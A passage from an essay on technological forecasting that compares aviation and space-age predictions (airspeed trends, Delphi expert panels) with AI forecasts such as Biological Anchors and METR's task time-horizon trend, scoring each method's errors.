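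In reply, Kokotajlo accepts that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but says that engines determined the decade when it happened. Lighter engines make the other problems easier, so inventors need fewer clever ideas. He argues that with an engine a hundred times as powerful for its weight, somebody would have flown even if the Wrights had never lived. He imagines, for example, a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright.

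That example doesn't work, because a low centre of gravity does not steady a craft that hangs from its rotors. More power didn't solve Langley's steering problem either. In 1914 pilots tried his rebuilt machine with an 80-horsepower engine, and none could turn it more than a few degrees. Alberto Santos-Dumont's 1906 flight in Paris supports the general point better. He flew 220 metres with a 50-horsepower engine in a machine he could barely steer. He probably would have done this without the Wrights, which suggests that one team's insights brought the first flight forward by only a few years.

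But a forecaster can use engine power to tell when flight was still out of reach, as it was in Cayley's day, more easily than to date the first flight. Once engines were good enough, the date depended on how long someone took to learn to steer. An inventor of the 1890s with the Wrights' wings, propellers and controls might well have flown with an engine like Ader's, but nobody had yet done the work to develop those parts.

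### Biological Anchors

The best-known threshold forecast in AI is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, usually called Biological Anchors. Its limiting input is computation, which Cotra measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, took about 10²³ of them. Scott Alexander explains the method and its errors in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026).

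Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology and gave each a weight. For the main ones, she started from the computing power of the human brain and adjusted for the length of the tasks the AI had to learn, from seconds to years, since longer tasks take more computation to practise. The largest guess was all the computation in the nervous systems of every animal in evolutionary history, which Cotra could estimate from nematode worms alone because other animals added little to the total.

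On the supply side, Cotra projected how much companies would spend, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed for a given result. Multiplying these gives the growth of effective computation. The waiting time is then:

years = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The forecast centred on the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

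By 2025 the research group Epoch AI had measured what actually happened, and John Crox compared the two models with its data. Both had expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the gap as about twelve factors of ten, which makes it possible to see roughly what the difference does to the date:

| Yearly growth | Models' assumption | Epoch AI's figure |
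|---|---|---|
| Computation | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to close a gap of 10¹² | 22 years | 12 years |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Cotra's own date was later than this simple calculation gives, because she spread her estimate over many anchors and did not expect spending to keep growing so fast. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it.

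Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Correcting only that figure would make effective computation grow 8.3-fold a year and close the gap in 13 years. Cotra had warned that this was the part she had studied least, with "very little research" behind it. She relied mainly on a comparison of six image-recognition programs. The best one from 2019 could match AlexNet, a 2012 program, with 44 times less computation, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can improve quickly at one narrow task with a clear score. But AlexNet's task had become easy, with little left to gain, and algorithms improved much faster at the hardest tasks.

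Better algorithms let AI achieve more with the same computing power, just as good propellers let the Flyer achieve more with the same engine. Cayley and Cotra both focused on power and made assumptions about the rest of the design. Cayley thought the rest was finished and expected air travel "soon", almost a century before the first aeroplane flew. Cotra thought it would improve slowly, and her forecast date now looks too late.

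### The dispute over what went wrong

Alexander partially defends Cotra's model, which he considers sound except for one wrong parameter. He credits Cotra with seeing in 2020 that progress would come from larger computers and would be smooth enough to measure. He argues that the anchors critics mocked made little difference because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, would barely change the result.

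He is more critical of the report's confidence. It gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as the median forecast made in early 2026. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had pointed out that this was because the model treated quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single fixed numbers. If Cotra had entered a range for each, early dates would have received more probability, and she might have seen how much the result depended on the figure she knew least about.

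A critic on LessWrong rejects the defence. The critic argues that rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel and five such inputs usually leave the answer within a factor of about five. But an input with no connection to the question makes the estimate unreliable. In the critic's view, the computation in nematodes has no bearing on how hard AI is to build, so including it should have made readers doubt the process that produced the other anchors. If an economist's low forecast for growth assumed the return of Christ and the high one assumed visiting aliens, a sensible figure in the middle would not restore anyone's trust.

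The arithmetic partly supports the critic. At the growth rate Cotra assumed, an anchor ten times too high delays the forecast date by less than two years, but one ten billion times too high delays it by 18. If anchors that were far too high and far too low cancelled out, they did so by luck, which Alexander concedes is possible.

Alexander and the critic also disagree about Yudkowsky, who had argued that a new discovery would make the report's calculations irrelevant, probably before the 2050s. Alexander sees no such discovery so far. The closest candidate is test-time compute, the practice since 2024 of letting a model work for longer before it answers, and he considers it too small to explain the error. The critic says test-time compute is exactly what Yudkowsky meant. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had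 used about a hundred times more than the one before, and yet progress sped up. Another reader replied that longer thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

Finally, the critic argues that forecasts should be judged by their results, and that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky right. That is the correct test, but neither side can apply it yet. AGI had not arrived by December 2026, so the critic is judging a forecast of the 2050s against newer forecasts. If AGI arrives in 2030, Cotra's median date will have a signed error of −23 years and an error ratio of 0.3. That would be a large miss, but a much smaller one in proportion than Wilbur Wright's.

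## Extrapolating records of speed and altitude

Cotra had to guess how much computation transformative AI would need before she could use trends to estimate a date. Trend extrapolation doesn't always require such a guess. The forecaster plots past measurements, such as the speed of the fastest aeroplane, fits a curve to them and extends it. The method is easy to use because the forecaster doesn't need to know why the measurements rose, but the curve doesn't show when they will stop rising.

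### Fitting a curve to the airspeed record

According to *How Predictable Is Space Exploration?* (Howell, 2020), the traditional approach is to fit a model of capability against time or effort and then extend it. The forecaster first chooses a shape, such as a straight line, which adds the same number of miles per hour every year, or an exponential curve, which adds the same percentage. Forecasters usually fit a straight line by least squares, which means finding the line that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between it and the measurements. For an exponential curve, they do the same with the logarithms of the speeds, because constant percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

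Suppose someone at the end of 1953 had used these five official records:

| Year | Pilot | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Maurice Prévost | 127 |
| 1923 | Alford Williams | 267 |
| 1934 | Francesco Agello | 441 |
| 1945 | Hugh Wilson | 606 |
| 1953 | Frank Everest | 755 |

Least squares gives:

straight line: speed = 742 + 15.6 × (year − 1953)

exponential curve: speed = 852 × 1.044^(year − 1953)

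The straight line passes within about 13 mph of all five records. The exponential curve, which doubles every 16 years, is already 97 mph too high in 1953. On this evidence, almost anyone would have chosen the straight line.

| Year | Straight line (mph) | Exponential curve (mph) | Actual record (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 790 | 970 | 1,132 |
| 1965 | 930 | 1,430 | 2,070 |
| 1976 | 1,100 | 2,300 | 2,193 |
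| 2026 | 1,880 | 19,900 | 2,193 |

The straight line fitted the past better, but by 1965 it gave less than half the actual speed. The exponential curve was also too low in 1965, came within 5% in 1976 and is now nine times too high. The close match in 1976 was mostly luck, because the record had risen quickly above the curve and was levelling off as the curve caught up.

An American SR-71 set the 1976 record, and nobody has beaten it in the fifty years since. The rocket-powered X-15 had flown at 4,520 mph in 1967, but a bomber carried it into the air, so the flight did not qualify.

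### Jumps ahead of the trend

The straight line failed because a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph in March 1956. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, looked for similar jumps in the history of technology to learn how likely AI is to make one.

AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early it came. If a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the previous rate, so the jump came 95 years early. By this measure, the Delta 2 came 19 years early.

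The group examined 38 trends in 21 case studies and found 88 jumps worth more than ten years, 39 of them worth at least a century. In most cases the earlier trend was too short or uneven to say confidently what should have come next, and only 20 of the 88 jumps were clearly outside any plausible continuation. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump, but this is not a base rate, because the group deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The group treats its figures as a loose upper limit.

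| Year | Measure | Event | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Altitude: 42,300 m | Paris Gun | 227 |
| 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic: 106 knots | Alcock and Brown's flight | 351 |
| 1938 | Speed across the Atlantic: 174 knots | Focke-Wulf Condor | 19 |
| 1942 | Altitude: 85,000 m | V-2 rocket | 120 |
| 1945 | Speed across the Atlantic: 288 knots | Lockheed Constellation | 25 |
| 1956 | Airspeed: 1,132 mph | Fairey Delta 2 | 19 |
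| 1957 | Speed across the Atlantic: about 10,000 knots | Soviet R-7 missile | About 500 |

The Paris Gun was a German weapon that shelled Paris from about 75 miles away. It fired its shells high because they could travel further in thin air. Someone extrapolating the altitude record in 1917 would have expected it to take over two centuries longer to reach that height than it did, but an artillery engineer who knew the shell's speed could have calculated the height in an afternoon.

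Alcock and Brown's jump has a different explanation, given in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). The Wright Flyer flew at about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But an aeroplane could not set a transatlantic speed record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record. Once their range was long enough, all that progress entered the record at once, and Alcock and Brown crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

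So the same aircraft can produce a fairly smooth trend or a huge jump, depending on what the forecaster measures. The same is true of chess programs. AI Impacts found that their ratings never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. Yet people remember a sudden change, because they were watching for a computer to beat the world champion, which happened in 1997.

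### The Air Force curve of 1953

Enthusiasts for trend extrapolation often tell a story in which US Air Force staff, in about 1953, plotted the top speed of vehicles over time and extended the curve. It predicted satellites within a few years, and Sputnik went into orbit in 1957. Extended further, the same curve reached absurd speeds by the 1980s.

The story comes mainly from G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer. No original of the chart has turned up, so nobody can check which vehicles it included, what shape the curve had, or whether anyone in the Air Force took it seriously. People may remember the story, like Wilbur Wright's "fifty years", because of what happened next.

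A satellite in low orbit travels at about 17,500 mph. The exponential curve fitted to the airspeed records doesn't reach that speed until 2023, so the Air Force must have included rockets in the chart to get 1957. The fastest rocket by 1953 was Bumper, a two-stage American one that had reached 5,150 mph in 1949. To get from there to orbital speed by 1957, the record had to double every four and a half years. At that rate, it would have reached 800,000 mph in 1982 and the speed of light in 2026. The fastest that people have travelled is 24,791 mph, on Apollo 10 in 1969.

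Rockets had been improving more slowly than that in the 1940s, so a curve that hit 1957 probably also had a growth rate that kept rising. Such a curve can reach infinity at a definite date. Grace describes how the size of the British navy's largest ships followed a curve of this kind for two centuries, and would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for forty years.

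If Stine's account is right, the curve gave a better date for the first satellite than most experts did. But the date also depended on decisions that no one could have predicted from speed records. The American and Soviet governments both announced satellite projects in the summer of 1955, two years after the chart. After 1957 there was less reason to go faster, because a spacecraft that exceeds orbital speed climbs away from the Earth, which is useful only for going to the Moon or beyond.

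### Airliners that followed bombers

Ralph Lenz, an engineer at the Air Force's Aeronautical Systems Division, suggested a more careful method in his 1962 report *Technological Forecasting*. Bombers got new engines and wings before transport aircraft did, so he used bomber speeds to forecast the speeds of future transports. The forecaster measures how many years the transport speed curve lags behind the bomber curve, then shifts the bomber curve later by that many years.

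The Boeing B-47 bomber, for example, first flew in 1947 and could reach about 600 mph. The Boeing 707, which was about as fast, began carrying passengers in 1958. Applying the same delay of 11 years to later bombers gives:

| Bomber | First flight | Top speed | Equally fast airliner due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convair B-58 | 1956 | Twice the speed of sound | 1967 | Concorde entered service in 1976 |
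| North American XB-70 | 1964 | Three times the speed of sound | 1975 | Nobody has built one |

The forecast is nine years too early for the B-58 and already more than fifty years too early for the XB-70. The B-58 error ratio is about 1.8, measured from 1956.

Lenz's method did have one advantage over extending the airliner curve by itself. In 1961, President Kennedy cancelled the B-70 as a working bomber, leaving only two research prototypes, and no later American bomber has matched their speed. A forecaster who counted the cancellation, rather than just plotting the fastest prototypes, would have had a warning, ten years before Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, that bombers were no longer leading airliners to higher speeds.

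### Why speeds stopped rising, and who could have known

Cegłowski's explanation, that existing airliners were good enough, was easier to see afterwards than in 1953. Heating, however, was predictable from a textbook. Air that an aircraft brings to a halt against its nose heats up according to this formula, with temperatures in kelvins:

temperature = outside temperature × (1 + 0.2 × Mach number²)

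The Mach number is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. At the height where airliners cruise, the air is at about −57°C, which gives:

| Mach number | Temperature at the nose |
|---|---|
| 0.85 (Boeing 747) | −25°C |
| 2 (Concorde) | 117°C |
| 3 (XB-70) | 333°C |
| 6 | 1,500°C |

Ordinary aluminium alloys weaken during long periods at temperatures much higher than Concorde's, so a faster aircraft needs steel or titanium and costs far more. Engineers were already discussing this "thermal barrier" in the 1950s. They could have used it to predict the speeds at which further gains would become expensive, but not when speed records would stop, because the SR-71 flew past Mach 3 with a titanium skin.

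The value of extra speed was also predictable. London and New York are about 3,450 miles apart, so doubling an airliner's speed from 300 to 600 mph saves five and three-quarter hours. The next doubling saves less than three hours, and the one after that less than an hour and a half. A faster plane doesn't shorten the trip to the airport or the wait for luggage. Flying faster than sound also takes more fuel, because wings then produce much more drag for the same lift. Concorde burned roughly as much fuel across the Atlantic as a Boeing 747, which carried about four times as many people.

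Noise was harder to judge. Pilots had been making sonic booms since 1947, but nobody knew how many the public would tolerate until the US government tested them over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964. About a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which closed many of the most useful routes.

A careful forecaster in 1965 could therefore have doubted that airliners would go much beyond Mach 2, though the speed record itself gave no reason for doubt. AI Impacts puts the record's growth at 129 mph a year after the Delta 2, compared with 16 mph a year before. Anyone who extended the faster pace from the 1965 record would have expected about 3,500 mph by 1976, which was about 1,300 mph too high. The armed forces had paid for most of the record-breaking aircraft, and missiles and satellites were taking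 over the jobs those aircraft did.

### METR's task time horizon

The closest equivalent in AI today is a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It shows the task time horizon, which is the length of tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and measures each task's length by how long the successful attempts took. It then gives the tasks to a model, fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. The model usually works several times faster than a person, so a time horizon of two hours doesn't mean that it runs for two hours.

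*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced time horizons as a measure and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

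A full-time worker puts in about 167 hours a month and 2,000 a year. To find when the time horizon would reach a given length, count the doublings still needed and multiply by the doubling time:

months = log₂(target length ÷ present time horizon) × doubling time

A working month is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours, and a working year is 6.2.

| Assumption | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
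| Doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| The same, but the present time horizon is 2.3 times shorter | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| Doubling every 7 months | June 2028 | July 2030 |

The figure of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A consistent error in the human times could move every time horizon by that factor in either direction, but it would change the dates by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people, a bias that the reanalysis could not test and that might still affect the doubling time.

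METR defends its exponential curve by arguing that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because the height at which an S-shaped curve will flatten can hardly be estimated from its early part. Both points are reasonable, but in 1953 the straight line through the airspeed records also fitted better than the alternative.

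One forecast from this trend is nearly due. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. After a model reached about 12 hours the next month, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to the forecast she had abandoned. The comparison is imperfect because METR had by then added new, harder tasks. Measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old ones.

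### What could break the trend

Airspeed and speed across the Atlantic followed different trends although both measured aeroplanes, and progress may also differ between kinds of AI work. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them, as it can for METR's main tasks. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on several measures when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that it may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR has started testing such tasks. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

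AI companies' own work also gives lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well its agents did on the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs OpenAI's models. These results suggest a 50% time horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure.

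Under Lenz's method, this gap is a delay of about three doublings, or eleven months, if messy work follows the same curve as METR's tasks at a ninth of the length. The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is widening instead. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard, and finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. By September the extrapolated time horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

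The 80% standard may exaggerate the difference. If a quarter of a company's tasks are impossible because of a missing file or a bad idea, no model can complete 80% of them. Naam acknowledges this objection, and also that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of OpenAI's. Five months is also a short time over which to measure a growth rate. But if models really do improve more slowly at messy work, shifting METR's curve later by a fixed number of months gives dates that are too early.

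Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models have already passed this easy stretch. Nobody yet knows whether difficulty will level off again or rise more steeply between tasks that take a working week and tasks that take a working year.

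Money and computing power could also run short, since companies cannot devote more than 100% of their computing to a successful training method. Demand for more capable models looks less likely to fail than demand for faster airliners did. Each doubling of an airliner's speed saved passengers half as much time as the previous doubling, but a model that can do a month's work unaided is probably worth more to an employer than one that can do a day's.

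The trend could also steepen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a METR study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The study reportedly found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The navy's ships showed the same pattern of a steadily rising growth rate before the 1860s.

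The trend may continue after METR can no longer measure it. Someone has to spend a year on a task to confirm that it takes a year, and at the present rate the time horizon would grow tenfold in that time.

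## Expert panels on the future of space

Trend extrapolation needs a quantity that can be measured year after year. A Moon base either exists or doesn't, so forecasters in the 1960s had no trend to extend. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, asked experts to estimate dates instead.

RAND researchers had used horse-racing forecasts to study how to combine several opinions into a better one, because racing experts publish forecasts every day and anyone can check them within 24 hours. Gordon (2016) recalls in *The Delphi Method* that the researchers also noticed two problems with meetings of experts. The loudest person may prevail over the one with the best argument, and people don't like to abandon an opinion in front of their colleagues. To avoid these problems, RAND developed the Delphi panel, named after the Greek oracle. Its members fill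 in questionnaires without knowing who else is taking part, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

### Four rounds by post

For the first published Delphi study, in 1964, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half worked for or advised RAND. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov, and William Pickering, whose laboratory built American lunar and planetary probes. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart.

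On the science panel, for example, members first suggested possible breakthroughs. In the second round, they spread probabilities for each one over a series of periods running past 2013, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year in which each person's cumulative probability reached 50%. Someone who gave an event a 40% chance by 1972 and a 60% chance by 1978 would have a 50% date of about 1975. The panel's median date was the middle one of its members' 50% dates. In later rounds, Gordon and Helmer reported the majority view, asked dissenters for their reasons and sent those reasons to everyone. They also reworded unclear questions and dropped events on which the panel already agreed.

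The participation figures imply that 29 people took part in the space panel, but that only six completed all four rounds and 13 completed just one.

### The space forecasts scored

The two dates for rendezvous in orbit come from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research's *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, the proceedings of a 1967 symposium. The other dates come from Gordon and Helmer, who listed the events in order of median date. That order sets limits on several of the medians.

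| Event | Panel's median date | What happened | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet rendezvous in orbit | 1964 | 1967 | +3 |
| American rendezvous in orbit | 1967 | 1965 | −2 |
| Uncrewed craft that can inspect and destroy satellites | 1967 | 1968 (Soviet test) | +1 |
| Soviet crew flies past the Moon | 1967–68 | Never | No date possible |
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1969 | +1 |
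| American crew flies past the Moon | 1968–70 | 1968 | −2 to 0 |
| People land on the Moon | 1968–70 | 1969 | −1 to +1 |
| Lasers in regular use for space communications | 1968–70 | 2016 | +46 to +48 |
| Space station for ten people | 1970–84 | Not yet as a regular crew | At least +42 |
| Reusable, manoeuvrable spacecraft | 1970–84 | 1981 (space shuttle) | −3 to +11 |
| People fly past Mars and Venus | By 1984 | Not yet | At least +42 |
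| Permanent Moon base | By 1984 | Not yet | At least +42 |
| People land on Mars | By 1990 | Not yet | At least +36 |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | Not yet | At least +36 |
| Commercial travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | Not yet | At least +26 |

Gordon and Helmer wrote that people would have landed on Mars by 2000, but the panel expected it sooner. They listed the landing ahead of propellant production on the Moon, which had a median date of 1990, and left it out of their description of the world in 1984. The panel's median was therefore probably between 1984 and 1990.

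The same descriptions misled Mullins, who scored the worldwide satellite system as 15 years early because Gordon and Helmer had included it in their picture of 1984. The panel's median forecast was 1968, with a quartile range of 1967 to 1970, so the system arrived one year after the median and within the range. Correcting this forecast would change the average signed error Mullins found for expert opinion from −6.3 years to about −5.5. Other events in the picture of 1984 also had much earlier medians, so the experts were probably less pessimistic than Mullins's figures suggest.

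### Why the early dates were so good

At the end of 1970, this panel's record would have looked impressive. Its forecasts for the American rendezvous, the satellite system and the two American Moon flights were off by no more than two years.

Its quartile ranges for the near future were also narrow. The panel gave 1970 as the median date for astronauts inspecting satellites in orbit, with a range of 1970 to 1974. The science panel gave the same median for cheap, effective birth control, but with a range of 1970 to 1983. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space ranges were narrow for events up to 15 years ahead and attributed this to the "rather firm timetable" that the specialists expected to keep. NASA was already paying for Gemini, which carried out the rendezvous, and for Apollo. Congress had passed a law in 1962 creating the company that would run American communications satellites. The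 experts knew these plans and correctly expected them to work, but they were forecasting a few projects that were already under way and that they were close to.

The panel's bad misses before 1970 were on events that had no American timetable. The Soviet Union sent tortoises around the Moon in September 1968 but never sent a crew. Lasers seemed promising in 1964, four years after the first one worked, but regular laser communication service between satellites began only in 2016.

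After 1970, most of the crewed projects did not happen, while uncrewed spacecraft did much better. The panel expected small probes to leave the solar system only after people had landed on Mars. Pioneer 10 launched on a path out of the solar system in 1972 and passed the orbit of the outermost planet in 1983. The panel also expected permanent uncrewed research stations on nearby planets by 2000, and Mars has continuously had at least one working lander or rover since January 2004. Decades later, Gordon used a Mars landing as his example when explaining Delphi. One reason his hypothetical expert gave for a late date was that robots can do everything people can, so there is little reason to pay to send people.

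Some panelists foresaw the difficulty. In the last round, Gordon and Helmer relayed to the panel a minority view that making propellant on the Moon would take at least 50 years, if it happened at all, because moving the machinery there would cost too much. Others thought a Mars base was at least 50 years away because it would be so hard to supply. The panel's median date for making propellant on the Moon stayed at 1990. The panel did reject some ideas, such as a military force on the Moon, for which its median answer was "never".

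It was hard to separate whether engineers could succeed from whether anyone would pay. Gordon and Helmer separated the two for weapons by asking for one date if existing policies continued and another if the government started a crash programme. The crash programme cut the expected wait by at least half for more than half of the weapons. When the panel had to guess which policy the government would choose, its forecasts became about 30% less precise. Gordon and Helmer published no such pair of dates for space. Apollo was a crash programme, and a panel would have given a much earlier date for the Moon base if it expected another.

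### How sure the panel was

Gordon and Helmer measured how uncertainty grew with distance. On average, the quartile range ran from two-thirds of the median wait to five-thirds of it. They also asked the science, automation and space panels when they would be 90% sure that an event had happened, and the typical answer was 1.8 times the median wait:

quartile range = 1964 + ⅔ × median wait to 1964 + 5⁄3 × median wait

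90% date = 1964 + 1.8 × median wait

A forecast of a Moon base by 1984 implies a wait of at most 20 years. If the forecast followed the average pattern, half the panel's answers fell between about 1977 and 1997, and a typical member was 90% sure of a base by 2000. For people on Mars, the same pattern with a median of 1990 puts half the answers between 1981 and 2007, with a typical member 90% sure by 2011.

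These are averages, and particular events could differ widely from them. The actual quartile range for lunar propellant was 1980 to 2020, wider than the 1981 to 2007 that the rule gives. For commercial rocket travel, the range ran from 1985 to "never", so at least a quarter of the panel doubted it would ever happen, and they may still be right.

The 90% dates allow a rough test of calibration. The panel gave 28 events a median date of 2000 or earlier. If its members were well calibrated, about three of those should have missed their 90% dates. At least seven did:

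- a Soviet crewed flight past the Moon
- laser communications
- a crewed flight past Mars and Venus
- a temporary Moon base for two people
- a permanent Moon base
- a Mars landing
- propellant made on the Moon

Most of the seven misses that make the forecasters look overconfident come from one wrong assumption, that governments would keep funding exploration as they had in 1964. Three of the seven required people to return to the Moon, where nobody has landed since 1972. A forecaster who makes one mistake like this can look well calibrated on every event before the funding stops and badly overconfident on every event after it.

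### What the feedback did

The panels' answers moved closer together between rounds. Across all the repeated questions, the last quartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first, and the ratio for space was almost the same (0.63).

Some answers changed greatly between rounds. The science panel's median date for widespread use of drugs that change personality was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. The median moved 67 years in about four months, so it is weak evidence of when this would happen. Gordon and Helmer could not say how much their rewording of the question or the change in some of the panel's members had contributed to the shift.

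Rewording also affected a forecast about AI. The automation panel first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and the upper end of its quartile range was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The range narrowed to 1985–2025, and then to 1984–2000, with a median of 1990, after they explained what "understand" meant. Much of this agreement came from replacing a very hard question with an easier one. No machine came close to the easier goal until the language models of the 2020s.

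Norman Dalkey, one of the RAND researchers who developed Delphi, told the 1967 symposium about an experiment on feedback. Thirty-four people answered 20 almanac-style factual questions. In the second round, 23 of them saw how the group had answered, and the other 11 reconsidered without that feedback. On nearly all the questions, both groups' answers converged by similar amounts, and the people without feedback were just as accurate. But those who received feedback always ended up inside their original quartile range, whereas the others did so on only 13 of the 20 questions. Feedback seems to have done no more for accuracy than reconsidering alone, but it kept the group within its original range.

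Dalkey also reported that the median usually moved towards the truth over the rounds, which supports the method. In another experiment, however, the second-round answers were more accurate than those from the fourth. He suggested that the ten students had grown tired or had already shared everything they knew. His questions also had answers that somebody in the group might know or be able to work out. Nobody in 1964 knew when people would land on Mars, so the panel had no such knowledge to share.

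An Air Force colonel named Davis, who was in the symposium's audience, said his office had found that an S-shaped growth curve fitted the space panel's dates well. According to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Dalkey replied that the curve might describe how technology would develop or only how the experts thought. The panel's forecasts for the years after Apollo failed, which makes the second explanation more likely for that period.

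Feedback doesn't fully explain the panel's error about the Moon base, because the panel's median was already far too early. If we undo the effect of feedback by making the upper half of the quartile range 1.6 times as wide, the range ends in about 2005 instead of 1997, and there was still no base by then.

### An attack from inside RAND

Ten years after the first study, RAND published a report, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), that advised governments and companies to stop using Delphi. Sackman examined about 150 studies and judged the method by the professional standards for questionnaires and experiments on people. He objected that researchers chose "experts" without a clear rule, that vague questions produced answers nobody could interpret, and that panels made snap judgements about complicated matters. He called their agreement "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".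 He also cited considerable evidence that the answers of experts and lay people were often impossible to tell apart.

His most serious objection was that nobody had checked the forecasts against anything outside the panel. Without such a check, a panel could agree closely and still be wrong, and its sponsors would not find out for decades.

The record of the space panel supports part of this. The panel's agreement was a good guide to accuracy only when its members shared real information about projects under way, rather than just an expectation. But Sackman had no such record in 1974, and he wrote that he was suggesting, not proving, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He also did not compare Delphi with trend curves, simulations or any other forecasting method. A government that gave up Delphi on his advice would still have needed another way to forecast dates, and committee meetings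 have the faults that Delphi was meant to remove.

Gordon defends the method on different grounds. He says a panel's answers represent only that panel and may not match another panel's, but that much of the value lies in the reasons people give for extreme answers. The minority's reasons for doubting a Moon industry were more useful than the median. But in defending Delphi this way, Gordon gives up the claim that made it popular, that a panel can predict when things will happen, since people who quote the 1964 study quote its dates.

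His own review of the study lists successes such as organ transplants, automated translation and oral contraceptives, and "big misses" such as fusion power and the Mars landing. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), a short article for RAND, also finds that many of the predictions came true. Neither review checks most of the successes against the panel's dates, and a forecast judged without its deadline is more likely to count as correct the longer one waits. Oral contraceptives had been on sale in the United States since 1960, so predicting them was hardly a forecast. Bauman does check the panel's population figures, which put the world at 8 billion people by 2100, although it already had 7.8 billion by 2020.

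### New experts, new dates for Mars

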